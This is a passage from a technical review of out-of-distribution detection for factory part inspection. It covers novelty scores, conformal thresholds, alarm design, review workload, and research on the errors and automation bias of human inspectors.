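In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of assumption is often false. Feature-based scores test whether an image has unusual features, and scores based on logits or probabilities test whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither shows whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. For example, a dirty gear may look unusual even though gears were in the training data, and an unseen spacer may look like an ordinary flange.

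In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the problem lies in the features. For several networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear "oracle" classifier on the features of both known and OOD images. A real detector wouldn't have the OOD images to learn from, but even the oracle couldn't fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which goes too far because the oracle was linear and used only the features just before the logits. A score such as GRAM might find differences in earlier layers.

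Even when the features contain the right information, a detector may rely on the wrong ones. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful feature directions for a particular OOD dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Likewise, tuning a station's detector to the grooves on spacers could make it worse at detecting long screws.

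Low confidence can also make a known image look OOD. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other known images, and uncertainty scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Training several networks may not solve this either. Disagreement between them reflects how much the training data leaves undecided, so it should shrink as training images are added. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection based on this kind of uncertainty got worse with more training data. They varied only the last layer of one network, so the result may not fully apply to the ensembles that Thuy and Benoit tested. Still, it suggests that a plant with many images of each part should check whether an ensemble still helps.

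Training a CIFAR-10 network on miscellaneous outlier images improved its detection of most unfamiliar classes, but it also lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. A classifier trained this way might mislabel more gears when a station's lamp dims.

A separate model of what known parts look like can't estimate how common an image is among unseen parts, which the likelihood ratio g(x) also requires. When Li and colleagues made a statistical model fit the features of known ImageNet images better, it became worse at detecting OOD images.

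The argument explains why detectors fail, but not how often. A score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. For example, GRAM detected about 80% of the far OOD items in ICONIC-444 with a false-flag rate of 5%.

### Learning from the running line

A plant can get some of the missing information from its own camera, whose unlabelled images include the unseen parts. Franc and colleagues use such images in a method called POSCOD.

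The method trains a second classifier to tell the original training images from recent line images. A gear should look the same in both sets, so this classifier can't do better than chance on it. Spacers appear only on the line, so it can learn to recognise them as line images.

Let ρ(x) be how many times more common an image is on the line than in the training set. If the second classifier learned from equal numbers of both and gives an image a 60% probability of coming from the line, ρ is 60/40, or 1.5. The line is a mixture of known and unseen parts, so

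ρ(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x)

and therefore

g(x) = (ρ(x) − (1 − π)) / π

If half the parts on the line are unseen, a ρ of 1.5 gives a g of 2. The method can also estimate π, the share of unseen parts. For an image that only known parts produce, g is 0 and ρ is at its lowest possible value, 1 − π.

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with ImageNet as the known data and an unlabelled mixture in which half the images were OOD. They weighted errors and misses equally and averaged the risk over all possible false-flag limits. With NINCO as the OOD data, the average risk was 7.4% for POSCOD, 13.6% for the softmax probability and 13.0% for the best combination of existing scores they list.

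The reported advantage held over a wide range of shares of OOD images, but the station's share of one in 1,000 makes the task much harder. At the earlier cut-off, where g is 4, ρ is only 1.003. The second classifier would have to give such an image a 50.07% probability of coming from the line, compared with 50% for an image equally common among known and unseen parts. A distinctive spacer whose image is 1,000 times more common among unseen parts than among known ones would be easier to detect, because ρ would be about 2 and the probability about 67%.

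The method also assumes that known parts look the same in both sets. If someone has replaced a lamp since the training images were taken, the second classifier may learn to recognise the new lighting, and the station would flag ordinary gears. The OOD images in the test came from the same collections as those in the unlabelled mixture, so the experiment shows how well POSCOD detects kinds of object that have already appeared on the line. This doesn't guarantee that it will detect kinds introduced later.

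WOODS, an earlier method, trains the classifier and the detector together to flag as many line images as possible while limiting false flags on the known training images and preserving the classifier's accuracy. Because of the limit on false flags, most of the extra images it flags should show unseen parts. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, calls this use of unlabelled data the most realistic approach it tested, but its mixture, too, was about half OOD images. *Medix* (2025) likewise treats line data as known data with some contamination. For factories, the most useful next test would include very few unseen parts.

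### Do larger models solve the problem?

A network that has learned from millions of varied images might already have a feature for the groove on a spacer. Krumpl and colleagues tested this on the almond task with larger networks, most of which had learned from ImageNet before the almonds. The table gives the miss rates with 5% false flags:

| Network | ViM, near | ViM, far | GRAM, near | GRAM, far |
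|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P, almonds only | 84.1% | 86.7% | 35.0% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXt-P, pretrained | 30.7% | 31.1% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 23.4% | 21.6% | 36.6% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B, pretrained | 53.0% | 44.9% | 35.0% | 24.3% |

Pretraining made ViM far better on ConvNeXt-P but made GRAM worse on far OOD items. ViM also missed roughly twice as many items with ViT-B as with ConvNeXt-T, though ViT-B has about three times as many weights. A pretrained network can help, but the plant has to choose the network and the score together.

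Krumpl and colleagues also tested CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. Even with improved descriptions of the almond classes, it labelled only 34.7% of the known items correctly. Its basic novelty score missed 96.1% of near OOD items and 98.7% of far ones, worse than random flagging. A version that learned from a few almond images reached 78.5% accuracy but still missed about 90% of both groups. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such close-up industrial images are rare on the web, so even the almonds differ from CLIP's training data. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) similarly argues that the match between image and text becomes unreliable when images differ from the model's training data.

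Results from 2026 with newer models are mixed. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 94.3% for telling CIFAR-100 images from near-OOD CIFAR-10 images. The detector used DINOv3-L, a large pretrained network, without class labels or further training. This is a strong result for a difficult pair of datasets, but AUROC doesn't measure the miss rate at a strict threshold.

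*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports miss rates for a new set of OOD images taken from ImageNet's validation set. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the best result for ResNet50 was a miss rate of 80.2%. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, lowered this to 64.4%. For models that match images with text, adding a list of words for things outside the known classes usually helped, but the results depended heavily on which words were chosen. A plant could list likely foreign objects in the same way, but the list would have the same limit as an "other" class.

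The newest general-purpose models recognise objects much better than CLIP. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models performed well at recognition and at telling similar objects apart. Such a model might well notice that a spacer isn't a flange. But to replace a novelty score, it would also have to raise few false flags over thousands of ordinary parts and answer before each part reaches the gate.

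A model's instructions can also prevent it from reporting unseen parts. In *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models*, Cao and Tao (2026) used GPT-4o, an older multimodal model, to sort wafer maps into six failure patterns without further training. It labelled 93.8% of the maps correctly on one dataset and 81.3% on another. But the instructions required exactly one of the six labels, so the model could not report a new pattern. A plant could easily add "none of these" to the instructions, but would then need to measure how often the model used that answer correctly.

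Specialised inspection models also misjudge many products. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports 73.9% accuracy at telling normal products from defective ones on MMAD, a set of industrial questions. Two other models with extra training in reasoning scored 68.8% and 64.5%, below the 70.5% of the model they started from, although they described defects better. These models answer in words instead of giving a score, so a plant can't reduce false flags just by moving a threshold. *RobustMAD* (2026) adds that MMAD's multiple-choice questions don't resemble the open questions of real inspection.

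### New defects on machined parts

ICONIC-444 consists mostly of food images, but in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied washers, pins, screws and nuts from real production lines. Their dataset, Open-Industry, contains 2,400 3D scans with five types of defect: bumps, dents, scratches, scars and deformations. The paper lists 20 component types, but its sample counts and results cover 15.

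The researchers trained detectors on normal parts and a few labelled defects, then tested them on types of defect they had left out of training. This imitates a factory that has examples of scratches but doesn't yet have any of dents. Defects are hard to find in these scans because they cover only 1.2% of the measured points on average.

Their own method stores features of normal surfaces in one memory bank and features of real and simulated defects in another. A part gets a high score if some point on it is far from the normal features, and a higher one if that point is also close to the stored defects. With five labelled defects for training, the method averaged an AUROC of 84.4% on the new defect types, while four adapted versions of older methods scored between 57.2% and 67.1%.

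With ten labelled examples of familiar defects, the new method became better at locating the defects but slightly worse at deciding which parts had unfamiliar ones, as its AUROC fell to 82.7%. Liang and colleagues report no miss rate at a fixed false-flag rate. In ICONIC-444, nearest neighbours had a similar AUROC of 84.3% on near OOD items and missed 65.5% of them at a 1% false-flag rate, but the miss rate on machined parts could be quite different.

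*UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a later stage of the problem, because a plant can use the system only after someone has noticed a new type of defect and collected example images. Given those images, the system can find the defect without retraining. The paper's benchmark uses five images for each type. The system found new defects considerably better than earlier systems of this kind.

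## Setting the threshold and estimating the review workload

The threshold on the novelty score determines how many parts people have to review each day. The plant can control the false-flag rate using only known parts, which it has plenty of, but it can't test a threshold on the unseen parts it will receive.

### Choosing a threshold from known parts

Engineers set the threshold using images of known parts that they held out of training. They compute a novelty score for each image and sort the scores from highest to lowest. With 1,000 held-out images and a tolerated false-flag rate of 1%, the threshold belongs near the tenth-highest score. Training images would make the threshold too low, because the network has adapted to them and they tend to get lower novelty scores than new images of the same parts. The station would then flag too many parts.

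Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with an exact guarantee, which comes from a field called conformal inference. It gives each new part x a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out parts that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out parts. The system flags the new part if its p-value is at most α, the tolerated false-flag rate. With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, it flags a part if at most nine held-out parts score at least as high, so the threshold is the tenth-highest held-out score.

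The threshold guarantees that a known part has at most a chance of α of being flagged. If the part comes from the same source as the held-out parts and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when added to the sorted list of held-out scores. The system flags it only in the top ten places, so the chance is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. Setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score would raise the chance to 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, even though exactly ten held-out parts score above it.

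The number of held-out parts also restricts how low the plant can set the p-value limit for flagging a part. With 50 held-out parts, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a system with a 1% limit would never flag anything. A 1% limit requires at least 99 held-out parts.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) stresses that the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the detector. Even random scores would keep false flags at 1%, but they would also miss 99% of the unseen parts.

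### How far off the threshold can be

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of images the plant might have held out, but the plant has only one set. If exactly 1% of all known parts score above some value, then about 10 of 1,000 held-out images will exceed it, give or take 3. A threshold estimated from those images to flag 1% of known parts will therefore typically flag between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

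According to Bates and colleagues, the station's true false-flag rate exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the illustrative station, ℓ is 10, so the rate averages 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. With 99,900 known parts a day, the station would average 999 false flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 314.

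This error doesn't average out from day to day, because it persists until someone moves the threshold. Chance alone changes the daily count by only about 31. One day of reviewers' answers is enough to estimate the true rate quite precisely, so the plant can correct the threshold soon after starting.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the theory on about 530,000 pictures of house numbers. They split the pictures into 53 sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false-flag rate, and measured the actual rate on the remaining pictures. The 53 rates varied around 10% much as the Beta distribution predicts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

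Stricter targets need more images. For a relative error of about 10%, a plant needs roughly 2,000 held-out images for a 5% target and 10,000 for a 1% target. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 images, a 1% target can lead to a true rate above 1.5%.

A plant that must stay below 1% can add a safety margin by using the sixth-highest of the station's 1,000 scores as the threshold. The Beta distribution then gives a 93% chance that the true rate is below 1%. This lowers the average rate to 0.6%, but the system also misses more unseen parts. Bates and colleagues developed corrections that provide this kind of margin for all thresholds at once.

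### When the held-out parts no longer match the belt

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the held-out parts and the new part is equally likely. Random, independent picks from the same stream of parts meet this condition. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data collected over time often don't. On a production line, for example, ageing lamps and batches from different suppliers can violate it.

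Suppose the station flags 0.5% of clean parts and 5.5% of rusty ones. If 10% of the held-out parts are rusty, the overall false-flag rate is 1.0%. If the share of rusty parts on the belt rises to 30%, the rate doubles to 2.0%, although the threshold hasn't moved.

A weighted version of the method can correct for this. It weights each held-out part by its kind's current share of parts on the belt divided by that kind's share of the held-out set. A rusty part would count three times and a clean one 0.78 times, which raises the threshold. The correction is exact only if the weights are right, and it can't help if the held-out set contains no rusty parts.

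The plant could also collect a fresh held-out set from the belt, but some of those images may show unseen parts. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this usually makes the system flag too few parts. If five of the 1,000 images show spacers with very high scores, the tenth-highest score overall is only the fifth-highest among known parts. The false-flag rate then falls to about 0.5%, and more unseen parts get through. At the illustrative station, 1,000 random images would include only about one unseen part, so the effect would be small.

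### Controlling the miss rate instead

A threshold set from known parts doesn't limit the miss rate. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) points out that thresholds accepting 95% of known images missed 60% to 96% of OOD images in a public benchmark. The paper's system uses reviewers' answers to keep the miss rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

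The system starts by sending every item to a human reviewer. Each OOD item the reviewer finds improves the estimate of how many such items would pass at each possible threshold. Once the upper confidence limit for the miss rate falls below 5%, the system begins to accept the most familiar-looking items. It still sends a random 20% of the accepted items to review, and it gives each OOD item found in that sample five times the weight to account for the 80% that nobody checks.

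In simulations, the system needed 14,167 items to find a usable threshold when 2.5% of them were OOD, and 1,770 when 20% were. Both samples contained about 354 OOD items. At the illustrative station, 354 unseen parts take three and a half days to arrive, and people would have to review all 100,000 parts a day until then.

The workload would remain high afterwards. With the score distributions in the simulation, a 5% miss rate requires flagging about 11% of known items, or nearly 11,000 a day at the station. Random checks would add almost 18,000 more. This approach makes more sense where unseen items are common or where missing one is very dangerous, as in Vishwakarma and colleagues' example of medical scans.

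The guarantee also assumes that the mix of OOD items stays the same. The system can adapt to changes by basing its estimate on a window of only the most recent OOD items. With a shorter window, the system responds to a change sooner, but the estimate is less precise. *ASAT* (2025), a related system, updates the novelty score as well as the threshold but still assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

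### The station's daily workload

Suppose the station uses GRAM, and its unseen parts are as hard to detect as the near OOD items in ICONIC-444. GRAM missed 54.6% of those at a 1% false-flag rate and 35.7% at 5%. If a review takes 10 seconds, the daily workload is:

| | 1% false flags | 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Known parts to review | 999 | 4,995 |
| Unseen parts to review | 45 | 64 |
| Unseen parts accepted | 55 | 36 |
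| Reviews per unseen part caught | 23 | 79 |
| Working time | 2.9 hours | 14.1 hours |

Moving from 1% to 5% adds 3,996 known parts to the workload and catches 19 more unseen ones, or about one for every 210 extra reviews. At the earlier illustrative costs of 0.05 per review and 10 per missed part, the extra reviews cost about 201 and prevent about 189 in damage, so they save money only if they also correct enough ordinary errors.

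Even at 1%, about 96% of the flags are false, which makes the rare unseen parts easier for reviewers to overlook. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend controlling this percentage, called the false discovery rate, because it measures wasted investigation effort. The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of m parts from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/m times the tolerated share of false flags, and flags the k parts with the lowest p-values.

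At the station, this procedure would usually flag nothing. With 1,000 held-out parts, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. To keep the share of flags that are false below 20% in a day's 100,000 parts, the procedure would need about 500 parts with that p-value. On an average day, at most 200 would have it, including the 100 unseen parts and about 100 known parts that happen to score higher than every held-out one. A larger held-out set would help only with unseen parts that score higher than almost all known ones.

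### The Karlsruhe method: accept, discard or ask a person

A plant can also start from its costs or its number of reviewers and work back to a threshold. Zander, Pan and colleagues, in *Finding optimal decision boundaries for human intervention in one-class machine-learning models*, do this for defect inspection. Their method, developed in Karlsruhe, uses two boundaries on an outlier score. The system accepts items below the lower boundary, discards items above the upper one and sends everything in between to a person. The average cost per item is:

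C = C_f(q) · A + c_r · D + c_l · H

- A is the share of all items that the system or a person accepts, and q is the share of those that are defective.
- C_f(q) is the resulting cost per accepted item. It can rise faster than q, for example because many defects damage the plant's reputation.
- D is the share of all items that are good but automatically discarded, at a cost of c_r each.
- H is the share that a person inspects, at a cost of c_l each.

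The researchers fit one bell curve to the scores of good items and another to those of defective items. The curves give the values of A, q, D and H for any pair of boundaries, and a computer searches for the pair with the lowest cost. If the boundaries in that pair coincide, human inspection isn't worth its cost.

The upper boundary is simple to set when the score is an accurate probability p that the item is defective. Discarding the item wastes c_r · (1 − p) on average, while inspecting it costs c_l. If a good item is worth 20 inspections, the system should discard only items with p above 95%.

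When defects are rare, Zander and colleagues suggest dropping the upper boundary and having a person review every suspicious item. The number of available reviewers then determines the lower boundary. If the station's staff can handle 1,500 reviews a day and about 50 of the flagged parts are unseen, that leaves about 1,450 reviews for known parts, so the threshold can flag about 1.45% of them.

The cost results come from a simulation based on PatchCore's scores for wood images. The researchers assumed 1% of items were defective and tried many combinations of costs. For more than 90% of the combinations, they found boundaries that cut costs by an average of 57% compared with the single cut-off that gave the best F1 score on the test images.

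That comparison probably exaggerates the value of human inspection. The F1 cut-off ignores costs, and it was chosen on a test set with 60 defective items and 19 good ones, a very different mixture from the simulated production line. Some of the saving may therefore come from choosing a better cut-off, which doesn't require a person. A fairer baseline would be the single cut-off that minimizes the same costs.

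Nineteen good items are also too few to show how often good wood gets an unusually high score, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. A statistical test rejected that assumption for all the other products in the dataset. The simulation also assumed that human inspectors make no mistakes.

### Runs of the same new part

The workload calculation uses the number of unseen parts but not their arrival times. These parts may come in runs, such as the delivery with 500 spacers, and then the plant mainly needs to catch one of the first few.

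If the system missed each spacer independently with a probability of 54.6%, its chance of missing all of the first ten would be 0.546¹⁰, or 0.2%. But GRAM missed 90.6% of the wood pellets in the almond task, and at that miss rate the chance would be 37%. The pellet miss rate was measured at a false-flag rate of 5%, so it would be at least as high at 1%.

Suppose the system misses 90.6% of parts from half of all new part types and 18.6% of parts from the other half. The average miss rate is still 54.6%, but the chance that the first ten parts of a new type all pass undetected is about 19%.

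Misses are also unlikely to be independent. Machined spacers look almost identical, so if one gets a low novelty score, the next probably will too. The calculation is therefore likely to be too optimistic, although differences in how the spacers lie on the belt may make their scores less similar.

### Alarms that count flags

An unusual number of flags can also reveal a run, even if reviewers don't recognise the first few spacers. In a window of 1,000 parts, the expected number of flags is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. A common rule in quality control sets the alarm limit three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more flags.

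If 500 spacers arrive in a row and the system misses 90.6% of them, a window that contains them all has about 52 flags, and the alarm goes off. If only one part in ten is a spacer, a window of the same length has about 18 flags, which is usually too few to trigger the alarm. At that rate, a window of 5,000 parts would contain all 500 spacers and about 92 flags, well above its limit of about 71. Longer windows therefore help detect diluted runs, but more spacers pass before the alarm goes off.

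A station that checks 100 separate 1,000-part windows a day will get a false alarm from the 20-flag limit about every three days. If an unlucky threshold has raised the true false-flag rate to 1.3%, it will get about four false alarms a day. The plant should therefore calculate the alarm limit from the station's measured false-flag rate, not from its target.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) criticises rolling-window tests because they don't control the chance of a false alarm over continuous monitoring. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe an alternative called a conformal martingale, which resembles a gambler's capital. The capital starts at 1, and each new part multiplies it by a factor that depends on its p-value. One version uses 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 1% multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 100% halves it.

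For known parts, the factor averages 1, so the bets are fair and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. Three parts in a row with p-values of 1% would raise the capital from 1 to 125 and set off the alarm.

The drawback is that the capital usually shrinks while nothing unusual happens. After 1,000 ordinary parts, it would typically be around 10⁻⁸⁴, and would then take 123 parts in a row with p-values of 1% to reach 100. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses procedures such as CUSUM, which in effect measures growth from the capital's lowest earlier point. This makes the alarm faster but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms, so the plant can only control how often they occur. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing alarms of this kind can still have long delays.

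The 1% limit also requires each bet to be fair given all the earlier ones. A station that compares every part with the same 1,000 held-out images may not meet this condition, because any error in that set affects every p-value. Even a small bias can accumulate over 100,000 parts a day.

Once a reviewer has confirmed a new part, the station can also temporarily raise the assumed share of unseen parts in the earlier cost rule, much as Zander and colleagues suggest doing with the share of defective items after finding one. This lowers the cut-off, so the station reviews many more parts during the period when another spacer is most likely to appear.

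## How well human reviewers handle flagged parts

The workload figures so far assume that a reviewer who sees a spacer recognises it. But review is only worthwhile if people judge flagged parts better than the classifier would have, and inspectors make more mistakes than many plants expect. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, notes that the engineers who design a product often write its inspection procedure too, wrongly assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate. Error rates of 20% to 30% are typical for most inspection tasks.

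### How often inspectors are wrong

In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See reports an experiment by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Eighty-two working inspectors checked 140 weapon parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the acceptable ones.

The test plan in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) required inspectors to have at least a year of experience and to train to 90% accuracy before the test. They spent about a minute inspecting each part, a small foil tab. In preliminary results, their accuracy ranged from about 10% for some kinds of defect to about 90% for others.

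The experiment also tested second opinions. After judging 100 tabs, each inspector judged 40 more that an earlier inspector had rated with low or medium confidence. See suggested in preliminary slides that this might improve accuracy, but the final analysis found it neither effective nor efficient. The approach also can't correct mistakes the first inspector made with high confidence.

Error rates in other industrial inspection are no better. Leach and Morris (1998), in *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, measured error rates of 47% for inspection by eye and 24% for magnetic particle inspection. According to See and colleagues, only very simple accept-or-reject tasks have error rates as low as one in 1,000.

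With a false-flag rate of 1%, reviewers at the illustrative station receive 999 known parts and 45 unseen ones a day. At the Sandia error rates, they would recognise 38 of the unseen parts and wrongly set aside 350 of the known ones, so about 66% of their decisions would be right. If the classifier labels 98% of the flagged known parts correctly, its labels would be correct for about 94% of all the flagged parts.

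Review could still save money because the errors have different costs. At 10 each, the 38 unseen parts would have caused 380 in damage, and the reviews cost about 52. If each known part wrongly set aside costs 0.1, because someone checks it again and returns it to the line, the station gains about 293 a day. If each costs 1, because it is scrapped, the station loses about 22. The station should therefore recheck parts that a reviewer marks "none of these" before scrapping any.

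Telling a spacer from a flange is probably easier than finding a wrinkle in foil, so the station's reviewers may do better than this. A plant can check by mixing parts of known type into the review queue.

### Rare parts in the review queue

Only about 4% of the station's reviews would involve an unseen part. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. See and colleagues list the defect rate among the factors that affect industrial inspection, but the experiments described here come from medicine, baggage screening and psychology laboratories.

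People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Clinicians were also affected in the mammography study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, missing cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

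Novelty scores help with this problem because they make unseen parts far more common in the review queue than on the belt. Flagging more parts adds work and lowers the share of unseen parts in the queue, which may make reviewers more likely to overlook them.

Caruso and colleagues explain that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target, not how well they can see it. The direction of the change depends partly on feedback. People who are told after each answer whether they were right tend to become reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time into categories sometimes begin to include items they would previously have left out.

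The station's reviewers also judge one part at a time, so they might start to call dirty gears "none of these". PharmTech (2010), a pharmaceutical trade magazine, describes a similar case. Stopper inspectors who had no standard for comparison began to reject any dot they could see, including some their supervisors couldn't find even when the inspectors pointed them out. The company set a minimum size for defects and gave each inspector a reference card. Within one shift, the share of stoppers rejected for spots fell back to its usual 2% to 5%.

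Adding known targets to the queue can reduce misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on them, and false alarms remained rare.

However, the benefit depended on how closely the probes resembled the target. When students looked for both T and O, probes helped more with the letter that appeared more often among them. At the station, putting old spacers in the queue might help reviewers notice other rings but do little for a new, longer screw. A plant should use several kinds of unseen part as probes and change them regularly.

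Few other remedies help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing searchers down and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets was no better than having two people screen each case.

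### Following the machine's suggestion

Reviewers may also accept a wrong label because a machine suggested it. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) studied this in a simulated chocolate factory. The participants came from a university volunteer pool and were not trained inspectors.

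In one experiment, 30 people checked images of a mould with 81 chocolate bars. Before each image, a message gave a simulated AI system's verdict on the chocolate, either "faulty" or "okay". They then had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small fracture. They missed 32.7% of the fractures after a correct "faulty" verdict and 43.1% after an incorrect "okay" verdict.

In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message said "faulty". When the box was in the right place, participants missed 1.9% of the fractures. When it marked an intact bar while the fracture was elsewhere, they missed 54.1%, compared with 29.3% in matching trials without a box. Eye tracking showed that they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. Many apparently checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong and concluded that the whole mould was fine.

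Most of the boxes were correct, so they still reduced the overall error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. A station that highlights the region behind a high novelty score could produce the same mixed results. A box around the spacer's groove would help the reviewer, but a box around a patch of rust might draw attention away from the groove.

Experienced reviewers may be less easily misled by a machine's advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Studies that found bias under similar conditions had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the others used online workers who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

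### Should the reviewer see the classifier's guess?

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared showing people a model's guess with hiding it. They asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 wildlife photographs contained an animal. The model had passed all 80 to a person because its confidence was low, and the researchers chose them so that its guess was right for half.

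Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they knew nothing about the model. Telling them only that the model had deferred to them raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. When they saw only the model's guess, their accuracy was lower, at about 56%. A correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

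At those rates, showing the guess improves average accuracy only if the guess is right for more than 63% of the images. The station's classifier is right for about 94% of flagged parts, but it is always wrong for unseen parts. In a day, correct guesses would prevent about 50 errors on known parts, at a cost of 1 each. Wrong guesses would add about two errors on known parts and four on unseen parts, at a total cost of about 41. The net saving would be only about 9, and it would become a loss if errors on unseen parts cost slightly more. Error rates for photographs of animals may not apply to machine parts, so a plant would need to test this with its own reviewers.

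Hiding the guess has its own risks. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI system gave separate predictions for three possible causes. One group of clinicians saw all its predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions with these unreliable predictions:

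| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden, with a message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra misses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. Clinicians could also see predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn their attention. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by only 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference properly.

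A flagged part has only one label, so the station is more like the wildlife experiment than the medical one. The best starting point is probably to hide the classifier's guess and tell reviewers why the part was flagged, for example because it looks unfamiliar or fits two types. The station could reveal the guess after the reviewer answers and ask the reviewer to look again if the two disagree. This would catch some of the reviewer's mistakes without influencing the first answer.

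### What belongs on the review screen

If the part is in a side tray, the reviewer can pick it up, turn it over and measure it. A reviewer who has only an image needs the original camera frame with a scale, because the classifier's resized patch doesn't show whether a screw is an M14 or an M20.

Reviewers also need known examples to compare parts against. See's slides list comparison standards among the recommended practices at a weapons plant. The nearest-neighbour score already finds the training images most similar to a new part, so the station could display those. But if all the nearest images show flanges, they reveal the classifier's guess to the reviewer. To avoid this, a station with five known types can show the closest examples of each type, and a warehouse with thousands of types could show the closest examples from several.

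Reviewers should be able to choose any of the known types, "none of these" or "can't tell". Without the last two options, a reviewer has to assign the spacer to one of the five types, just as the classifier does.

Choosing "none of these" should also take no more effort than choosing any other answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If "none of these" opens a long form, reviewers will probably label some spacers as flanges. The station can collect the details later.

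It also seems better to offer reviewers all the answers in one question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first chose the item that most resembled the target and then decided whether it was the target. The low-prevalence effect returned at the second step. The same problem may arise if reviewers first pick the closest known type and then confirm the match.

### One label, two labels or a full review

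A reviewer who chooses between two types needs less time than one who starts with no suggestions. Chu and Chung apply this idea to wafer maps in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (September 2026). Their system either labels a map automatically, offers an engineer two candidate labels, or sends the map for full review.

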